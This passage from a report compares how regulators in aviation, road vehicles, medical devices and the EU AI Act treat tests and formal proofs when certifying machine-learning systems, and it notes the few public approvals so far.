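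The medical text most relevant to this method is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) final guidance on predetermined change control plans, issued in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a learned model, such as retraining, and the tests that each new version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For verification-guided testing, the plan would have to specify the new verifier run, the fresh statistical suite and the limits that the results must meet.

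The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Developers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. A failure bound fits this wording well. The articles on testing and on accuracy do not require a formal proof, and they contain no guidance on how much weight to give one.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that these high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. For aviation and road vehicles, the Act works through sector rules instead of applying the duties directly, which is why EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act.

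The draft international specification ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 could eventually give developers in several sectors a common reference. ISO/IEC describes it as guidance on verifying and validating AI systems that covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | Status in October 2026 | Role of tests | Role of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Concept paper in use; binding rules proposed | Required on independent data and on the deployed version | Possible support for several objectives, case by case |
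| Aviation, US | Roadmap and individual issue papers | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project |
| Ordinary airborne software | DO-178C and DO-333 in use | Required | Can replace some tests if the method is sound |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 in use; ISO/PAS 8800 provisional | Central | Usually a supplement |
| Medical devices, US | FDA guidance in use | Must meet limits set in advance | No set credit |
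| High-risk AI, EU | Act in force; these duties postponed | Must use metrics and thresholds set in advance | No set credit |

### Approvals so far

No approval is publicly known to have relied on verification-guided test generation. This is weak evidence that none has, because manufacturers rarely publish what they submit to authorities.

The closest public example is a Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper for it, which records how Collins can show compliance. Collins chose a level D function that only gives advice, and used a compact network to replace a slower algorithm. Its submission described the network, the training data and test results on accuracy and reliability. The company's region-by-region proof method would suit such a network, but the published account doesn't mention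 it.

An approved issue paper records an agreement about evidence but does not approve the finished product. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected certification of PilotEye, a system that detects objects with a neural network, by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of that year. These forecasts are less informative than an issue paper because they do not show that an approval followed, or that a proof would have played any part in it.
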